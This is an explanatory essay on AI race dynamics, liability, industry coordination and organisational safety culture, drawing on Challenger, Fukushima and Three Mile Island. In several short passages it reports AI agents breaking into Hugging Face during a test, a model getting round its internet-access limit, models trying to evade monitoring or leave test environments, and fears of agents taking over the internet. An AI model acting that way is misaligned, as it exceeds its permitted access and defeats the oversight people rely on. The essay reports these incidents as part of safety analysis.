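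s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, where D is its lead. If D is at least as large as e, it can choose total safety without losing.

| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point by small steps. Suppose e = 1 and the leader starts with total safety and a lead of 0.3. The runner-up can win by cutting its safety to just below 0.7. The leader responds by giving up a little safety, the runner-up gives up a little more, and so on, with each step a sensible response to the one before. They stop only when the runner-up has no precautions left and the leader is down to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster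 that neither team wanted.

Enmity does not require malice. A company might dislike a rival's success because it would lose revenue, or because it fears what a hostile government would do with a powerful AI. In the model, these motives have the same effect, so a principled team horrified by the thought of its rival winning will cut its precautions as far as a greedy one.

Armstrong and colleagues also studied larger races, in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking, and the safer the race. If the maximum is close to 0, no team takes precautions. The following figures come from their formulas, with a maximum of 2 and e = 1.

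| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous mainly because they shrink the leader's advantage in capability, which allows the winner to be careful. When every team's capability is public, the average gap between the best two is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. However, if capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, more teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat many competitors.

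In the model, the safest condition is for no team to know any team's capability, including its own. A leader who knows that the runner-up is close has a reason to cut precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing can respond only to the average case. Public knowledge of capabilities is usually the most dangerous condition, though it can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when enmity and the maximum capability are both low. AI companies publish test scores for their new models, so they are probably closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. Keeping the scores secret would also have a drawback, since Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

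These percentages are not forecasts. The teams in the model know how safe they are, whereas no AI company can say whether its precautions amount to 0.6 or 0.9, and an optimistic one might take a risk that it would refuse if it could measure it. The model has a single finish line, so nobody can learn from a small accident before a large one. It has no regulators, courts or customers, and no employees who might refuse to go along. Capabilities are fixed, so a leader cannot spur its rivals to improve. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of the simplifications, such as equal enmity between all teams. The model does show that a race can produce a very high risk even when everyone in it fully understands the danger and would give up something to avoid it.

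### The money at stake in 2026

The prize in the model is always worth 1. Investors put a price on one contender in November 2026, when Anthropic became the first leading developer of language models to sell shares on a stock exchange. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, with shares sold at $83 each. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total to more than $107 billion, and the deal valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. The shares ended their first day at $97.17, up 17 percent.

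Many reports called SpaceX's offering the largest in history, though that depends on what one counts. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) notes that SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, or $85.7 billion in total after selling the extra shares the offering allowed.

Anthropic's obligations probably matter more for safety than the sum it raised. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that the company had committed to spending about $895.4 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due, and the company also has to pay salaries. Anthropic can draw on the money from its offering, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was roughly 13 times that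 of a year earlier. But it can meet its commitments only if it keeps growing quickly, and releasing a model late makes that harder. In STAMP's terms, signing those contracts was a control action, much like the invented board's decision about bonuses.

The Paypers cites two people who told Reuters in October that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors before Anthropic's listing. OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the offering's success increased the pressure on OpenAI to move quickly.

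On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. Each of the seven founders now has a stake worth more than $20 billion, but they have pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to charity. The pledge weakens their personal motive to hurry but does not reduce the company's computing bill. These figures are evidence of a motive to cut corners, but not evidence that Anthropic has skipped any particular test.

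Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect against the country's greatest adversaries. In a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, which also quotes DePue, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that staff had warned executives and the board for years that outsiders could easily obtain the company's secrets. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

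DePue was writing about protection from spies and thieves, but his statement is relevant here because extra security can slow research, much as extra safety tests do. It is not evidence that OpenAI released a dangerous model. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and takes the responsibility seriously. One of Reuters' sources said that a senior executive had reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, so "can't" is too strong. But the reassignment came a month after OpenAI's agents, during a test, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That timing is consistent with Rasmussen's idea that people move back from the boundary of safe operation once they have seen it.

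### Do trust and liability reward caution?

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks competition pushes companies towards safety. In a post on 15 September 2026, he argued that every AI company already has the incentive and the ability to go as slowly as safety requires. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes his main reason: "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". Companies that neglect alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, would therefore fall behind. He added that a company whose models cause harm faces significant liability. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports his point that Meta had delayed its Muse agent to improve its security, without asking anyone else to wait.

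A customer preference for careful companies would directly challenge the race model, in which precautions only reduce a team's advantage. If business from these customers restored half of the advantage lost to precautions, a lead of 0.3 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.6 in the original model, and with e = 1 the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 40 percent. If it restored all of the lost advantage, teams would have no reason to cut precautions.

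Zuckerberg's argument works best for faults that customers can see. A business will soon abandon an agent that deletes its files. But Elaine Herzberg was not Uber's customer, and Hugging Face was not using the agents that broke into it. Customers also cannot punish a company for an accident during internal deployment if they never hear of it. For harms like these, his argument depends mostly on liability.

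Armstrong and colleagues left liability out, but it is easy to add. Let a team that causes a disaster pay a penalty p, measured as a share of the value of winning. Overtaking is then worth (s − D) − p(1 − s + D) to the runner-up, and the highest safety level the leader can afford becomes

s = (D + p + Dp)/(e + p).

In the model, with a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, a penalty worth half the prize cuts the chance of disaster from 70 to 37 percent. Liability can therefore reduce the risk a lot, but only if penalties are large relative to the prize. Thomas reports that Meta had recently agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. That is little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's value in November, and a penalty of that relative size would reduce the chance of disaster only from 70 to 69 percent.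 An AI catastrophe might lead to far larger claims, but past a certain point the company would go bankrupt, and its shareholders would lose no more than they had invested.

Zuckerberg's claim that companies can act alone is better supported. Cruise used two operators in each test car when its competitor Uber used one. Companies in the same race can evidently keep different safety margins, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the competition view. It fits the race model better, since in that model a team with a comfortable lead can take more care than a team without one. The delay of one Meta product by a few months is also limited evidence. It shows that a company can wait when it can bear the delay, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if waiting threatened its survival.

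### The case for coordination

If one company cannot safely slow down alone, several could slow down together. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made an early case for this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accepted that markets, liability and regulation can encourage companies to be responsible, but argued that competitive pressure could still lead them to invest too little in safety. In their account, a company has more reason to cooperate when it trusts the others to do the same, and when all of them gain more if cooperation succeeds and lose more if it fails. Cooperation is also more likely when a company risks little by being careful alone and would gain little by not cooperating when the others do.

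Their approach is more hopeful than the race model because it assumes people can change the payoffs. For instance, joint safety research can raise the value of cooperating, and letting outsiders check a company's work gives rivals a reason to believe its promises. Armstrong and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion mathematically and recommended that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge.

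In September 2026, the head of a leading developer wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which made progress much faster. The other was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He said he feared that such agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

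Amodei proposed three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed to, is to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones. Pacing, as he uses the term, means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so.

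Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because it is meant to stop rivals from making deals with one another. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), Felstead warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need the government's support, and asked for permission. Three days after his essay appeared, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulations.

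If a law bound every company, rivals would not need to make a deal. Amodei considered this the most effective method because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that the result would be much like a cartel, since only large, established companies could afford to comply. Lawmakers could meet part of this objection by limiting the rules to developers of the most capable models, but the rules would still burden a newcomer about to catch up. The race model usually favours fewer teams, which conflicts with competition law's aim of keeping as many in business as it can.

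Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained race for customers and investors is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The proposal may still be right, but a pace set by the leading company might suit that company, which is a good reason to leave the decision to someone else.

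National rules would also not affect the race between countries. According to Thomas, President Trump said two days after the essay appeared that China would benefit from doubts about AI's development, and some technology executives make the same argument against regulation. An American law could reduce the rivalry between American companies, but the United States would still be racing China as a single team, and the enmity between the two countries may well be higher than between the companies.

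Amodei thinks companies can act without waiting for governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices oblige others to match them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. If so, competition for staff can reward caution even when competition for customers does not, though his only evidence is his own experience as a recruiter.

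He also concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing others into both races at once, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. In the race model, a lead allows a company to be careful, but rivals never speed up in response. If a company's lead makes its rivals work faster, the lead will shrink, and the company will have less room to be careful.

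## Safety culture and warnings that go unheard

Companies under much the same competitive pressure can treat danger very differently. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent waves about 13 metres high towards two Japanese nuclear power stations. The water knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa station was closer to the epicentre but shut down safely. Both owners were private utilities under the same national regulator.

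Ryu and Meshkati (2014), in *Onagawa*, attribute the different outcomes at the Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plants in the 2011 tsunami to safety culture. Tohoku Electric built Onagawa 14.8 metres above the sea because an executive, Yanosuke Hirai, insisted on more protection than his colleagues thought necessary. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO cut a high bluff down to 10 metres, which made it cheaper to pump seawater and land equipment. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers asked for further study and had built no defence against such a wave by 2011.

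The safety-culture view is that some organisations are safer than others largely because of how they treat bad news. Staff in a good culture look for it, pass it on and act on it even when that costs money, rather than explaining it away or learning not to report it. Onagawa illustrates the view well but is weak evidence for it, because Ryu and Meshkati chose their pair of plants after the disaster. The earthquake also lowered the ground at Onagawa by about a metre, so the plant escaped narrowly, and a slightly larger wave might have given both companies the same reputation.

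### How a disaster incubates

The British sociologist Barry Turner examined 84 official reports on accidents and disasters for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) and found that trouble had usually built up for years, during what he called the *incubation period*. It starts when an organisation's beliefs about danger, and the precautions based on them, still seem adequate. Events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. The period ends with something nobody can ignore, such as a fire or a collapse. People revise their beliefs only after the rescue and the inquiry.

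One of his cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid down a hillside in October 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Waste had slid on the same hillside before, and in 1963 a council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school below. But the Board had no policy on the stability of its heaps, because people in the coal industry thought of danger as something underground.

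Turner identified several reasons organisations miss warnings. They tend to assume that outsiders who complain know less than their own staff. Information is often scattered, so each person has a piece that looks harmless. People may also fix a visible problem and believe they have dealt with the danger. At Aberfan, residents blamed the finest, wettest waste, and worried less once the National Coal Board stopped tipping it there.

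An incubation period is much easier to recognise after the disaster. Every large organisation has anomalies that nobody has explained, and most never hurt anyone. Turner's work gives managers a reason to look into them, but no reliable way to tell which ones are dangerous.

### How damage to the O-rings became normal

Unlike Aberfan's managers, who mostly failed to look for danger, NASA's engineers closely examined a growing danger for four years and kept judging it acceptable. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records and interviews with the people involved to explain how this happened.

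The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had a primary rubber O-ring and a secondary one behind it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had designed the joint so that hot gas would not damage either ring. Any burnt O-ring was therefore a departure from the design. Vaughan found that engineers and managers responded to such departures in the same five steps:

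1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as a burnt ring.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk had increased.
3. They reviewed the evidence, often with new tests and calculations.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back.

The safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, and they judged the next case against the damage they had just accepted. Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a standard as the new standard because no disaster follows.

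| Flight | What engineers found | Why they accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring for the first time | They blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring, and changed the way workers applied it |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings in two joints | Tests suggested that a ring would still seal with deeper damage than they ever expected to see |
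| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, there was soot behind primary rings, so gas had got past them | They thought such extreme cold was unlikely to return |
| April 1985 | Gas had burnt through a primary ring and begun to erode the secondary one | They concluded that a leak test had missed a badly seated ring, and raised the pressure of the test |

After the last of these discoveries, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it before each flight. In a July 1985 memo, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life.

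Vaughan argues that most managers followed NASA's rules, which allowed engineers to accept a risk if they had analysed it and written it up. She rejects the popular story that the managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each explanation in the table was plausible when the engineers gave it, but they needed a new one each time, which should have made them doubt that they understood the joint.

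### The night before the launch

Thirty-four people at Thiokol and two NASA centres held a teleconference on the evening of 27 January about the cold expected the next morning. Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C), far below the 53°F of the coldest previous launch. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time, and recommended against launching below 53°F.

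NASA's managers attacked the argument. Mulloy pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another manager, George Hardy, said the recommendation appalled him, though he would not launch against it. Thiokol's team left the call to confer. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, without giving the engineers a vote. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the dispute.

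Contractors usually had to show that a flight was safe, but Boisjoly later testified that on this night the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. When the evidence is too poor to show whether a cold joint will seal, the shuttle stays on the ground under the usual rule but flies under the reversed one. Vaughan adds that the NASA managers did not think they had changed the rule. They always questioned contractors harshly and demanded numbers, which normally made flights safer. This time they questioned people who wanted to stop the launch the same way, and Boisjoly had photographs of soot but no calculation.

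Data available before the Challenger launch linked low temperatures to damage in the shuttle's booster joints. The engineers' charts the evening before the launch didn't show this link because they concentrated on flights with damage, which had occurred at both high and low temperatures. The link appears only when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage in the boosters' main joints, compared with three of about 20 warmer flights. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used only data from before the launch and estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13 percent at 31°F and about 2 percent at 60°F.

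The presidential commission that investigated the accident gave more weight to commercial pressure, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. This is compatible with Vaughan's conclusion, because a wish to please NASA is a good explanation for why the managers changed their minds within half an hour, but does little to explain why careful engineers had accepted burnt O-rings since 1981.

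### Three ways to treat a messenger

Ron Westrum, another American sociologist, classified organisations by how they handle information. In *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004) he described three types.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Leaders' power | Rules and departments | The task |
| A messenger with bad news | Managers punish the messenger | Managers neglect the messenger | Managers train people to be messengers |
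| Responsibility | People avoid it | Each department keeps to its own | People share it |
| After a failure | Managers find a scapegoat | Managers apply the rules fairly | Managers start an inquiry |

Westrum thinks leaders create these cultures through what they reward, because staff notice and adapt. He also ranked responses to a warning. At worst, managers suppress it or isolate the person who gave it. They may instead play it down with public relations. Better organisations repair the fault (a local fix), look for the same fault elsewhere (a global fix), or investigate its underlying causes.

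The middle column is probably the most useful for understanding Challenger. Nobody fired Boisjoly for his memo, and Thiokol set up a team to work on the joint. But the team struggled to get resources while the flights continued. An organisation can let its engineers raise warnings freely and still fail to act effectively on them.

Westrum supported his types mainly with examples, and a large organisation can contain all three. Researchers have since turned the types into a questionnaire. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) used it to survey software workers and found that generative cultures were associated with faster and more reliable software delivery. However, the workers rated both their culture and their results, and an organisation can deliver software reliably without being safe.

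### When a low count is a bad sign

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, found by accident that error counts can mislead. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight units in two hospitals, where investigators had recorded drug errors over six months by reviewing charts and asking staff. She surveyed the staff about their teams and expected the better teams to make fewer errors. Instead, the units with better relationships and more supportive nurse managers had higher recorded error rates. Rates across the eight units ranged from about 2 to 24 errors per 1,000 patient-days.

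Good management seemed unlikely to be making nurses careless. Edmondson suspected that nurses in the better-managed units were more willing to talk about mistakes, and sent an assistant who did not know the error rates to observe and interview the nurses. He found large differences in openness, and the more open units tended to have more recorded errors. Edmondson could not show that the open units were safer, because she had only eight units and nobody knew the true number of errors. But she had good reason to doubt that the units with the lowest recorded counts were safer.

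The number of reported errors is the number of actual errors multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 90 percent of them, while another makes 40 and reports 25 percent. The first unit reports 18 errors and the second reports 10, so the second appears to make fewer errors even though it makes twice as many.

In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) checked the official injury logs of 38 construction companies against medical claims, a more accurate record. Companies whose workers rated the attitude to safety as poor had left 81 percent of eligible injuries out of their logs. Even those with good ratings had left out 47 percent.

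Edmondson then studied why people stayed silent. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) covers 51 teams at an American manufacturer. *Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, for instance by admitting a mistake or asking for help. More than 400 employees answered her survey, and people outside the teams who relied on their work rated its quality. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more to learn performed better. Once she allowed for psychological safety, a team's confidence in its own ability explained little about how much it learned. All the teams belonged to one company, though, and success may also make people feel safe.

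AI companies' incident figures need the same care. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts by models to evade monitoring. Their models may misbehave often, the companies may look hard for misbehavior, or both. A rival that reports a dozen incidents may have safer models or may have hardly looked. Rates from a fixed test are easier to interpret. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to leave its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs. Comparing two companies' rates still requires similar tests and equally good detection.

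### David Robinson's case against trial and error

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* notes that he spent three and a half years at the company, oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped draft its safety framework. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his argument that the debate had to go deeper than "specific rules or new laws" and deal with culture.

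Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear. In an NPR interview carried in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this worked well for chatbots, but that agents need much more rigour and redundancy because they take actions in the world. According to CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, he argues that trial and error guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems become more capable.

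This argument depends on how fast a company learns compared with how fast the harm from each failure grows. Suppose its fixes halve the number of failures each year, while more capable systems triple the harm that each failure does. Total harm then rises by half every year, even though the company is learning. If the harm per failure grew by only half, the total would fall by a quarter. Robinson gives no such figures, and probably nobody has them. He also fears an irreversible loss of control. A company could not use what it learned from such a failure, however well it had fixed smaller ones.

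He wants frontier developers to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection. In the NPR interview, he gives the example of a tired mechanic who ticks the wrong box before a flight. Other safeguards catch the mistake, so the passengers' safety does not depend on one person being alert. CursDeGuvernare also reports him saying that he had met no colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He may have missed somebody, but he oversaw 12 safety reports and would probably have met such experts if they had played much part in them.

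The comparison with nuclear power and aviation has limits. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that those industries also went through trial and error, and learned many of their precautions from disasters. AI companies can adopt these precautions without repeating the disasters, but only where the dangers are similar. An aircraft mechanic knows what a sound engine looks like, whereas nobody can yet inspect an AI model and confirm that it will behave well. Robinson recognises this. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him demanding that companies rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also demands new science to ensure that models make safe choices when unobserved, before anyone builds significantly more capable ones.

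His evidence includes two incidents at OpenAI, the first of which was the attack on Hugging Face in July. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that OpenAI then improved its security, but later disclosed that a model in training had got round a limit on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Westrum might call the improvements after July a local fix, although we cannot tell from two incidents whether OpenAI also looked for deeper causes.

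Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes Robinson describing such incidents as "typical of the industry", rather than of OpenAI alone, given how quickly and flexibly people work. This makes his essay awkward evidence for the culture view. If all the leading companies share a culture, differences in culture cannot explain why some are safer than others. Robinson blames the confidence of people who have succeeded by being confident, but rivalry between the companies could also explain why they all hurry, and his essay cannot separate the two causes.

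OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI also said it was strengthening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside evaluators and improving live monitoring. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI shelved a model that had failed the company's own safety tests in the week of the essay, so it does not ignore all bad news. But most of the measures OpenAI listed improve safeguards that had already proved inadequate, which is the pattern Robinson describes. Other staff at AI companies have alleged that warnings were ignored, but Robinson's argument does not require anyone to have silenced a warning.

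### Is "culture" only a name for what went wrong?

The term "safety culture" became common after international experts used it to explain the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Critics suspect that people still use it to explain accidents after the fact. An investigator finds skipped checks and ignored memos, concludes that the culture was poor, and then says that the poor culture caused the accident. The only evidence for the culture is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Had there been no accident, observers might have praised the same organisation as flexible.

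The sociologist Susan Silbey argues in *Taming Prometheus* (2009) that researchers often reduce culture to the attitudes of individuals, frequently those with the least authority, and so neglect conflicts of interest and unequal power. A company that takes this view can train its technicians to have better attitudes without changing its executives' bonuses.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is to measure culture first and count accidents afterwards. Researchers usually measure *safety climate* by surveying workers about how much priority their managers give to safety. In *A Group-Level Model of Safety Climate* (2000), the psychologist Dov Zohar surveyed 53 work groups in one manufacturing company and then recorded minor injuries for five months. Groups that reported a better climate later had fewer injuries, even after he adjusted for how risky their jobs were. Since the groups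 shared an employer, differences in the competition that companies face cannot explain the result.

In *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002), Zohar also tried to change the safety climate by giving some supervisors, and their managers, weekly feedback on how often the supervisors talked to their workers about safety. These supervisors began to discuss safety more, and their groups' injury rates fell and stayed lower. Supervisors' behaviour in the comparison groups did not change. This is stronger evidence than a survey because Zohar introduced the feedback and then observed what followed.

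Accidents also change what people say about safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined the available studies and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Climate also predicted injuries less well over longer periods, and some surveys inflated the connection by asking about things too close to injury itself. A poor safety climate therefore partly reflects workers' memory of earlier accidents. But climate still predicted later injuries, and workers' view of management's commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor.

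Most of these studies count cuts, falls and similar injuries, and a workplace that prevents those well can still be bad at preventing explosions. BP's refinery at Texas City had improved its injury rate before an explosion there killed 15 workers in March 2005. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had wrongly taken low injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

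Texas City also provides a rare measurement of safety culture shortly before a disaster. The refinery's management had hired a consultancy, Telos, to survey and interview its workers. In the January before the explosion, Telos found that workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophe and that many believed the company rewarded production and budgets ahead of safety (US Chemical Safety Board, 2007). Hindsight could not have shaped these findings, because they came before the explosion. But one correct warning does not show how often such surveys are right, because nobody counts the refineries where workers report similar fears and no explosion follows.

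Safety culture can therefore help predict everyday injuries, not just explain them afterwards. The evidence is much thinner for rare disasters, which are what Robinson fears. Outsiders' ratings of AI companies' risk culture would have to pass Zohar's test before anyone could treat them as forecasts. Raters would publish their scores first, and someone other than the company would count incidents later. The ratings would also need to measure behaviour that a company cannot easily fake, such as how many internal warnings led to a decision and how long each decision took.

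## Complex systems and unavoidable accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would eventually have a serious accident even if the organisation running them had an excellent safety culture. He made this case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Any part of a system can fail, including its operators and safety devices, so designers add alarms and backups. But occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw and defeat those precautions. Perrow thought such accidents were rare, but he called them "normal" because they came from the design of the system and trying harder would not prevent them all.

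Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, describes two properties that make a system vulnerable. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage of production to warm another, so a fault in one place can cause trouble somewhere unexpected. Perrow calls systems without this property linear. *Tight coupling* means the system has little slack. The process cannot wait, its steps must happen in a fixed order, and there are few substitutes for anything that breaks.

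| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

People can usually cope with one of these properties on its own. When a dam breaks, nobody can stop the water, but engineers understand what is happening. Surprises are common at a university, but staff have time to find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a system with both properties, operators do not have the time they need to understand a surprise.

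Testing cannot remove all the surprises, because parts can fail in too many combinations. A plant with 100 parts that can fail has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and more than 3.9 million possible groups of four. Nearly all of these may be harmless, but nobody can check every one to find the exceptions.

### Three Mile Island

Four failures came together at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow believed the operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own.

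One failure was a relief valve that stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Pockets of steam then formed inside the system, which the designers had not expected, and the instruments wrongly indicated that there was plenty of water. The operators cut back the emergency water supply, as their training required, and made the situation worse. These unexpected interactions were an example of interactive complexity. The plant was also tightly coupled, because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and the operators could not pause it while they worked out what was wrong. After about two hours, someone who had just arrived realised what was happening. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow thought that without the newcomer all of it could have melted and released large amounts of radioactivity.

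Perrow's verdict on Three Mile Island, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), was that "The system caused the accident, not the operators". He makes a good case for clearing the operators but a weaker one for clearing the company, since he admits that people at all levels of it did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adds that staff had for years dealt with minor faults through informal workarounds, which became standard practice. This is compatible with Perrow's explanation, as the paper says, but it means that Three Mile Island shows how small failures can combine in a badly run plant, not that a well-run plant would have had the same accident.

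Any activity with some risk will produce an accident if enough people do it for long enough, so accidents are "inevitable" in a weak sense even when management is good. For example, if 100 well-run nuclear plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the chance of at least one meltdown in 30 years is about 95 percent. Perrow's theory is interesting only if it makes the stronger claim that good management cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level in complex, tightly coupled systems.

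### Safeguards, authority and giving things up

His main reason is that safeguards are also parts of the system, so each one can fail or affect other parts in unexpected ways. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Backups are also less useful when one event can disable them all. Suppose that each of two pumps fails on 1 occasion in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail together on 1 occasion in 10,000. But if a flood also disables both on 1 occasion in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 900, and a third pump in the same room would barely reduce that chance. People may also take more risks because they trust the backup. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of Challenger, where confidence in the second O-ring contributed to the decision to launch.

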